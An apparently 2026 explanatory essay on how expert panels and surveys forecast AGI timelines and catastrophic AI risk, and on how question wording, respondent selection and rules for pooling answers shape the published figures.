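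Among the technical researchers who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. One gave government as their main affiliation. Their expertise suits questions about interpretability research, but they may misjudge how hard it is to do work that depends on institutions. Schuett and colleagues would like future panels to include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power, who have had to make audits and incident reporting work.

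Some people appear on several panels. Stuart Russell, Jessica Newman and Robert Trager, who have all graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, were also among the respondents in 2023.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi judged AI users and other affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to the risks, but these groups are largely absent from the panels, which recruited people for their expertise. Many countries also have little say in AI governance. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 118 that were party to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

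These absences could well affect which measures come first. None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey was about compensating people harmed by an AI system. The closest was that companies should notify people before releasing a model that will harm them. Respondents from civil society gave it 1.3 and those from universities and AI companies gave it 0.8, though again the difference wasn't statistically significant.

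## When do expert panels expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

The latest large panels expect AGI, or something close to it, in the 2040s or around 2050. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group gave an 80% chance. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, according to Portfolio.hu.

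These dates are fairly close, but the Institute's panel gave the later one even though its target is easier. The Institute's AGI only has to do non-physical work and can cost more than the people it replaces, whereas HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who could build HLMI could presumably also build the Institute's AGI, so AGI should come first or at the same time. The Institute's panel also had more evidence to go on, because it answered about 16 months after AI Impacts collected its responses in December 2024.

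Some of the gap may come from the different conditions set for each event. AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI arrives as soon as someone could build it. The Institute's AGI has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, which could take a few more years. Dates also depend on the exact event, the form of the question and the people who answer, and some of these effects are much larger than eight years.

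### What the 2050 date leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing by 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that agreement gives an unconditional forecast of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The Institute's conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60%. The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

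Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. The error can be large, and it can't be calculated without the individual answers. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI this century at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 20% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 30%, 16% and about 86%, and the median of those is 30%.

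AI Impacts' date has conditions too. AI Impacts asks respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the date doesn't account for a war or pandemic that stops research. In fitting curves to the answers, AI Impacts also assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually. Comparing 2042 with 2057 would therefore be no fairer than comparing 2042 with 2050.

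Experts can give a late date for AGI and still expect AI to have large effects before then. The Institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that the panel will have agreed by 2039 that AGI exists. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but the difference makes sense, because a system could transform the economy and still fall short of the Institute's definition of AGI in a few occupations.

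### How the dates have moved since 2016

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI four times in nearly identical words, so its surveys are the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates for the first three rounds, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents. The last column shows answers to the separate question of when every occupation will be fully automatable.

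| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

In 2016, surveyed experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years. In 2022 the expected wait was 38 years, so the forecast date had barely changed. The date then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys little more than a year apart. ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI came out between those surveys. By the end of 2024, the expected wait was down to 18 years.

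The researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the date for a 50% chance moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Near dates have less room to move, and in 2023 nearly all the tasks had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. Still, one year out of about ten is a much smaller change than the HLMI date's 13 years out of 38. Compared with 2016, 15 of the 18 original tasks had later dates. The HLMI date is a poor guide to what researchers expect of particular systems, and it may partly reflect a general mood about AI.

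Dates from other methods have moved earlier too. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power now give dates for AGI in the 2030s. They find the shift more convincing because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are probably less independent than they look, because the people who answer surveys, bet in markets and choose the assumptions for models all see the same new systems and read much of the same news.

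Before 2016, surveys were smaller and less regular. In one of the first modern ones, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned a small group at a conference on AGI in 2009. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 surveys on human-level AI or AGI, the earliest published in 1972. Every group forecast was later than 2030, and most were between 2035 and 2050. In the surveys from 2016 onwards, most were between 2040 and 2070. So the dates moved later for a while before the recent shift towards earlier ones. Today's forecast of 2042 is well within the range earlier panels gave.

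### Every task or every occupation

The two date columns in the table show the largest effect of a definition in any of these surveys. The gap between the two dates was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in 2024. This is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job.

A natural explanation, suggested by Sarma and colleagues, is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. A hospital might reasonably keep its surgeons long after a machine could replace them. But the question can't have meant this, because AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents may have ignored that instruction, though, and perhaps more of them did so when thinking about jobs.

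Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question mentioned the absence of major disruption. And before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People may well give a later date after picturing a specific job, such as a midwife's, than after only reading the phrase "every task". If that explains the gap, it is largely a framing effect, since the two events are nearly the same.

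The survey also produced a third estimate. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. If a field covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 at the same speed. The median of these projections in 2023 was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, but each person was judging a single field, and the last field to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

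News reports usually give only the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI result from the 2023 survey had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. He proposed treating the two as versions of one question and combining the answers. With that change and a different way of pooling individual forecasts, the date for a 50% chance moves from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is right. Averaging makes sense if respondents were thinking of the same event and the wording pushed their answers in different directions, but not if they had two events in mind, since the combined date would then describe neither.

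Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The poll was small, and the people who chose to answer may not be typical. Today's machines clearly don't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so many of these respondents must have had a much less demanding standard in mind than HLMI.

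An easier definition doesn't always lead to an earlier date, however. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines will do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should be easier than HLMI, but the date for a 50% chance was 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers about HLMI with the same method, the date was 2058. The two surveys questioned mostly different researchers, but many respondents seem not to read the definition closely and to answer for the idea of human-level AI they already have.

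### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey about AGI timelines can name a probability and ask for the year ("In how many years do you think there will be a 50% chance?"), or it can name a year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). A consistent person would give compatible answers to both. AI Impacts assigns one form to each respondent at random, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the wording, not the people.

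In the 2023 survey, respondents who had to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2040. Those who had to give probabilities put the same chance at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years, but the gap here is 17 years, so their range is, if anything, slightly low.

The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis differed depending on how the question was asked. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. Others, asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only when they were asked about 40 years. For full automation of all occupations, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 70 years, while the second group's was only 10% within 50 years.

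One possible reason is that only one form of the question lets people say that something won't happen. A sceptic asked how likely full automation is within ten years can answer 0%, which was the median answer. If asked instead when the chance will reach 50%, the sceptic can only give an enormous number. Some people evidently did, because the mean answer was 784,000 years.

But this can't be the whole explanation, since the same thing happens with a job that hardly anyone thinks is impossible to automate. The median respondent asked how likely it was that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 said 50%. Among those asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Perhaps people who see a list of years treat the earliest ones as "soon" and give them low probabilities, then raise the later ones only gradually, but nobody has shown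 this.

Zhang and colleagues also found this effect in a 2019 survey, where asking for years instead of probabilities made people's timelines 57% shorter. In their fullest analysis, the question format was the only feature of the survey or its respondents that clearly predicted the dates.

The form of the question makes the order of the latest panels' dates even more puzzling. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year AGI would arrive, which is closer to the form that produces early dates. AI Impacts' date of 2042 combines that form with the one that produces later dates. If the panels differed only in wording, the Institute's date should have been earlier than AI Impacts'.

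### Who was invited, and who replied

The remaining difference is who was asked. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also includes industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Economists may know less than machine-learning researchers about what the next model will do, but more about why offices take so long to adopt useful machines. If such people tend to expect slower change, a mixed panel would give later dates than one made up of machine-learning researchers. This could plausibly explain the eight-year gap, but neither organisation has tested it by putting its question to the other's panel.

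The Institute's superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, yet their date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. That gap is small for such an uncertain forecast. Despite their earlier date, the superforecasters gave slightly lower chances than the experts to AI being as important as agriculture or the rise of humans by 2040. At least for AGI dates, then, AI experts and skilled forecasters give similar answers.

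People who specialise in AGI are a more self-selected group. Those at the 2009 conference had chosen to spend several days on a subject that many AI researchers then considered far-fetched, and someone who thought AGI was centuries away would have had little reason to come. Heads of AI companies have also staked money and careers on rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues note that some of them expect AGI within one to four years, while Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what such leaders were warning about. The leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also have to persuade investors, so it is hard to say how much weight their dates deserve.

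Inviting everyone in a defined group avoids this kind of selection at the start, but the people who reply may still differ from those who don't. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after people invited by mistake were removed. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that low response rates are normal for such surveys. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that implies a rate of around 10% for a mailing of more than 20,000.

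A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply would answer differently from those who don't. In 2023 the team looked up personal details for a large number of non-respondents to check for such differences. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, so they made up roughly 7% of respondents instead of 10%, a gap too small to move the median much. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expect HLMI sooner than others do. Based on this difference alone, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date if everyone had answered.

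Timelines differ widely between regions. In the 2019 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America, so if the North American group said 40 years, the Asian group would typically have said about 20. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Nobody seems to know why. A panel recruited mostly through American contacts could therefore easily give a later date than a global one, even if its members were equally expert.

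These checks are inconclusive, because the team knows where the non-respondents studied but not when they expect HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found that the people who responded in 2019 were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had less influential papers on average. If the under-represented researchers at the leading companies expect HLMI sooner, as their bosses do, the forecast for the whole field would again be earlier than the published one.

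Even so, forecasts differ far more within each panel than between panels. Of the 2023 respondents asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, 15% put the chance at 10% or less and another 15% put it at 95% or more. These respondents publish at the same conferences and answered the same question in the same form. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. A reader therefore learns more about expert opinion from the width of a panel's range than from whether its median is 2042 or 2050.

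### How far the same people move

Most of the surveys in the AI Impacts series questioned a new sample each time, so when the date moves, people may have changed their minds or different people may have answered. In 2023, when the date jumped, AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues instead of two. The new venues probably didn't cause the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from them had similar opinions to the rest. But only surveying the same people again can show directly whether they have changed their minds.

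In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Of these, 49 had given usable answers to the same question in the same form both times. In 2016, this group's forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. In 2019, the date was 2076. The forecast wait had therefore grown from 46 years to 57.

The change was not statistically significant with only 49 people, so it could be noise. The group may also have been unusual, since only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and so it had fewer of the researchers who tend to give early dates. But this can't explain why the same people gave a later date the second time. The fresh sample in 2019 gave almost the same date as respondents to the full 2016 survey, and researchers now expected some specific abilities sooner. They thought AI would have a 50%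 chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059.

The Forecasting Research Institute now does this routinely. The first question it repeated, in spring 2026, was one from summer 2025 about AI's importance in 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About a quarter of participants moved by more than a full level, which is the distance from electricity to agriculture. Some 15% moved up by that much and 11% moved down, so most of these larger changes cancelled out in the average.

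## How are many experts' answers combined into one result?

Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by a given year at 5, 10, 30, 60 and 90%. The organiser could justify publishing 30%, 34% or 39% as the panel's answer, because there are several reasonable ways to combine probabilities.

The median is 30% and the mean is 39%.

The third rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 5% chance is odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and the other four answers become 0.111, 0.429, 1.5 and 9. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of their product:

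(0.053 × 0.111 × 0.429 × 1.5 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.51.

Converted back into a probability, this is 0.51 / 1.51, or 34%.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Without the 90% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Without the 5% | 45% | 48% | 47% |
| With 0.1% in place of 5% | 30% | 38% | 19% |

People often choose the median because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays the same and the mean barely moves, while the geometric mean of odds falls by almost half. But this panel is so small, and the gaps between its answers so wide, that the median moves by 10 or 15 points when an expert with an extreme answer leaves.

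That fall is reasonable if the sceptic has strong evidence for 0.1%, because such a person should count for more than someone who vaguely thinks AGI unlikely. But a careless or overconfident person who gave the same answer would have just as much influence, and a single answer of 0% would bring the whole panel's result to zero. Adamczewski considered this rule for the AI Impacts survey but couldn't apply it because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%.

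The right rule also depends on why the experts disagree, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows for pairs of answers. The mean is correct if one expert has the right account of the situation and nobody knows which one. This fits some disputes about AGI fairly well, such as whether developers can build it from existing parts or still need several new ideas. If each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right account, the combined answer is 39%. The mean works less well if each expert knows something different and all of them are partly right.

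### Pushing the result away from 50%

When experts have seen different evidence, the combined figure should sometimes be more extreme than any average of their answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two experts have each seen one toss come up heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. That is right if they saw the same toss. But if they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice and the chance is 3/4, while any average of their answers is still 2/3.

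Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled figure away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example, raising the odds from 2 to 3 takes a power of about 1.6. For the five AGI experts, a power of 1.5 turns 34% into 27%, and a power of 2 turns it into 21%. If the five had completely separate evidence and had all started from 50%, the correct power would be 5 and the result would be 3%, which would poorly summarise a panel where two of the five think AGI is more likely than not. But AGI experts read many of the same papers and use the same systems, so their situation is closer to that of two people who saw the same toss.

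Tammet and colleagues cite research in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm on any non-trivial problem. However, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an older judgement by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more complex methods.

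It isn't even obvious whether to raise or lower the average forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. That figure should go up, because the forecasters are above the usual 20% and so have evidently seen signs of rain. Moving it away from 50% would lower it instead.

The combined result can depend heavily on the probability experts started from. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both say 30%. If they started from 50%, both have found evidence against the event, and the combined chance is 16%. If they started from 10%, both have found evidence for it, and the combined chance is 62%. Rain forecasters can start from the known frequency of rain, but AGI has no such base rate. Experts may also overstate their evidence. In Tammet and colleagues' model, if two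 experts with separate evidence both overstate its strength by a factor of four, the pooled figure should move *towards* 50%. Without a base rate or a record of how much AGI experts exaggerate, it is safer not to adjust a panel's figure.

### From three answers to a curve

A date such as AI Impacts' 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) takes more work to calculate, because each respondent gives only three points, either the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance or the chances within 10, 20 and 40 years. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points by minimising the squared gaps between curve and points. They then averaged the heights of all the curves at each year. The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

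Three invented experts show how the averaging works.

| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Expert B | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean | 30% | 47% | 61% |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 70% |

If straight lines connect the values in the columns, the mean reaches 50% in about 2048 and the median in about 2050. Expert A's confidence makes the mean higher than the median at first, and expert C's doubts make it lower later. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six milestones he checked.

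The doubters have a particularly large effect on the result for the question about automating every occupation. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the average of the curves doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843. That year shouldn't be taken literally, because a large minority of the fitted curves stay close to zero for centuries, and the mean can't reach 80% until some of them rise.

AI Impacts fits curves to combine the two forms of the question, which Grace and colleagues weighted equally, and to estimate the chance for years nobody asked about. But this adds assumptions that respondents never saw. Each curve eventually approaches 100%, so no respondent can be counted as saying HLMI will never arrive, and the team recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years. A gamma curve also has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave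 a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

Adamczewski thinks more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, but using curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined curve. Switching from the mean to the median changed it considerably. He chose the median because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very little confidence that it is better. Zhang and colleagues combined their curves by taking the median of the curves' parameters, which produces a smooth curve for the group that may not match the views of anyone in it.

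The published graphs can also make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The band around AI Impacts' average curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Grace and colleagues point out that the band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%.

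### Giving better forecasters more weight

All these rules treat the experts as equals. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights them by their results on a test. Experts estimate quantities whose true values the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Cooke scores how well these ranges match the true values and how narrow they are, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges. He multiplies the two scores to get a weight, which can be zero for experts whose ranges fit the truth too badly.

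Suppose this test gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the experts who said 10%, 30% and 60%, and zero to the other two. The panel's figure is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 26%.

If the expert who said 90% had earned the weight of 0.5, instead of the one who said 10%, the combined figure would be 66%. Performance weighting can therefore change the result far more than the choice between a mean and a median.

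Supporters of the method argue that experts differ in skill and that a test can detect this better than a job title. Cooke and his supporters have found that performance weights usually beat equal weights, but the advantage is less clear on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Scores on a short test also depend heavily on luck. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 26% chance of giving two or more 90% ranges that miss the true value. An overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time, has a 15% chance of missing at most one.

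Suitable test questions are especially hard to write for AGI because they must have answers and test the same skill as the real question. A question about how long a software task AI will manage by the end of the year will have an answer, but it mostly tests whether someone can extend a recent trend. An expert could do this very well and still have no idea whether the trend will continue for 20 years, or whether success on software tasks will carry over to nursing.

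Benchmarks are also a weak source of questions. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that the models' training data may have included some of the test material. Even AI Impacts' questions about specific tasks would be hard to score. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. If no lab tries, there may be no way to tell whether a forecast was right. An organiser could still use near-term questions to identify people who are wildly overconfident, but a handful of such questions shouldn't determine whether the panel's answer is 26% or 66%.

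### Combining ratings

Ratings of proposals raise a similar problem, and there is no true value to check the result against. In this example, ten invented people rate three proposals from 1 to 10.

| Proposal | Ratings | Mean | Median | Share of 9s and 10s | Share of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for large training runs | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 60% | 60% |
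| Incident reporting | 8 from all ten | 8.0 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Outside audits | 9, 9, 9, 9, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 40% | 70% |

Licensing ranks first by the median and by the share of top ratings, but last by the mean. Some Delphi studies instead set a consensus threshold, such as 75% of raters giving a 7 or more. Only incident reporting would meet that threshold, although it ranks last by the share of top ratings. Audits would also meet a threshold of 70%, so organisers should choose the threshold before they see the answers.

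No rule is best for every purpose. Someone looking for a proposal with committed supporters might reasonably use the share of top ratings, while someone drafting a treaty that every country must accept should care more about the four people who strongly oppose licensing. The mean reflects both groups, but it counts the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The average grades that the Future of Life Institute gives companies also depend on treating steps as equal.

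The order can change in real panels too. In the 2026 Delphi of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities ranked first by estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030, at 21.5%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they tied for fourth when the experts chose their three greatest concerns. The two questions differ, so the experts weren't necessarily inconsistent.

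Adding up the estimates for different risks would also be a mistake. The five probabilities that NDTV Profit lists total about 90%, but the risks overlap, so one catastrophe could count under several of them. The researchers warn against merging the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

### How much the ranking of five governance models can bear

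The Millennium Project ranked its five governance models by their share of "high" and "very high" ratings, and it printed the full counts, so anyone can rank the models by other rules. In the last column, "very low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 5.

| Model | Raters | High or very high | Standard error (points) | Very high only | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | 179 | 50.3% | 3.7 | 16.8% | 3.43 |
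| UN AGI agency | 184 | 46.2% | 3.7 | 13.6% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI | 187 | 44.9% | 3.6 | 16.0% | 3.26 |
| Supervised chip centres | 180 | 41.7% | 3.7 | 13.9% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 190 | 41.1% | 3.6 | 13.2% | 3.16 |

The multi-stakeholder body comes first by every measure in the table, but the order of the other four models depends on the measure. The UN agency drops from second to fourth if only "very high" ratings are counted, and the last two models swap places if the models are ranked by mean rating. The multi-stakeholder body is also the only model with a median rating of "high", but its median would have been "50/50", like that of the other four, if one of its 90 favourable raters had chosen "50/50" instead.

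The standard error shows how much a share would typically vary by chance if the organisers repeated the study with new random samples of the same size. For a share *p* and *n* raters, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), so for the top model it is

√(0.503 × 0.497 / 179) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.

About 95% of such samples would give a result within two standard errors of the true share, which puts the top model at roughly 43 to 58% and the bottom one at 34 to 48%. (The 41 requirements have no published rater counts. A share near 50% would have a standard error of 7.5 points with 45 raters and 3.8 with 176.)

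For two separate groups of raters, the standard error of the difference between the top and bottom models would be 5.2 points. The actual difference is 9.2 points, or 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of about two. The largest gap between neighbouring models is only 4.1 points.

But mostly the same people rated all five models, so the groups weren't separate, and the comparison depends on how many raters favoured one model and not the other. Suppose 180 people rated both the top and the bottom model, with 90 in favour of the first and 74 in favour of the second. If 60 people favoured both, 30 favoured only the first and 14 only the second. The difference is 16 people, and its standard error is √(30 + 14) = 6.6, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors. If only 20 people favoured both, the split is 70 to 54, the standard error is 11.1 and the lead is only 1.4 standard errors.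 The published totals don't show how many people favoured both, but the Millennium Project could count them from the individual answers. Even then, the test should be stricter than usual, because this pair has the largest gap of the ten possible pairs.

These calculations also assume that people answered independently. But participants in a Real-Time Delphi can read one another's comments before rating anything, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

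The standard error also doesn't account for who chose to take part. The Millennium Project recruited the raters through its Nodes and other contacts, so they aren't a random sample of any wider group of experts. Even within the panel, 229 people answered at least one question but only 179 rated the top model. Its share would have been 61% if the other 50 had all favoured it and 39% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is wider than the one from sampling error and more than twice the gap between first and last place.

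## What do expert panels say about catastrophic risk, and can it be checked?

The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Nobody will ever be able to usefully score either forecast, so researchers have to test such numbers indirectly.

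### What the panels were asked

AI Impacts' main question is how likely respondents think AI advances are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline. It also doesn't define disempowerment, so respondents might disagree about whether it includes a future where people live comfortably while machines make every important decision.

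In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. Only 1,321 of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered this question, because the team gave each person two of its four questions about extremely bad outcomes. The 2022 survey had similar results. Grace and colleagues report that most participants in both years gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance.

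The wording made some difference. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the team's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10%, depending on the version of the question. When asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, only 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 10% or more. This is odd, because "extremely bad" should cover extinction and other disasters. Perhaps people gave bad outcomes less weight when they had to think about good ones at the same time.

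Wording can matter far more for people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a test in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude (six would be a factor of a million), depending on how the organisers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them.

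In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the main question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu. The doubled median exaggerates the change, because many people answer in round numbers and a fairly small group changing its mind can move the median that far. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, about the same as the highest share for any version in 2023. A quarter of the researchers still said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

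### The persuasion tournament and newer estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether forecasters who disagree about catastrophic risks would move closer together after long debate. It included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 4.75% for the general existential risk experts. The groups remained far apart after months of structured discussion.

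The eightfold ratio is approximate. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists, which overlap slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures probably refer to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is how Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes the Institute's spring 2026 question.

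| Panel | Event | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |

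"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. In the Delphi by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks if business continues as usual. That is over 30 times the Institute's 0.3% for the same year, but the Delphi's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, while the Institute's threshold of 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people. A single very damaging cyberattack could meet the Delphi's financial threshold without killing anyone.

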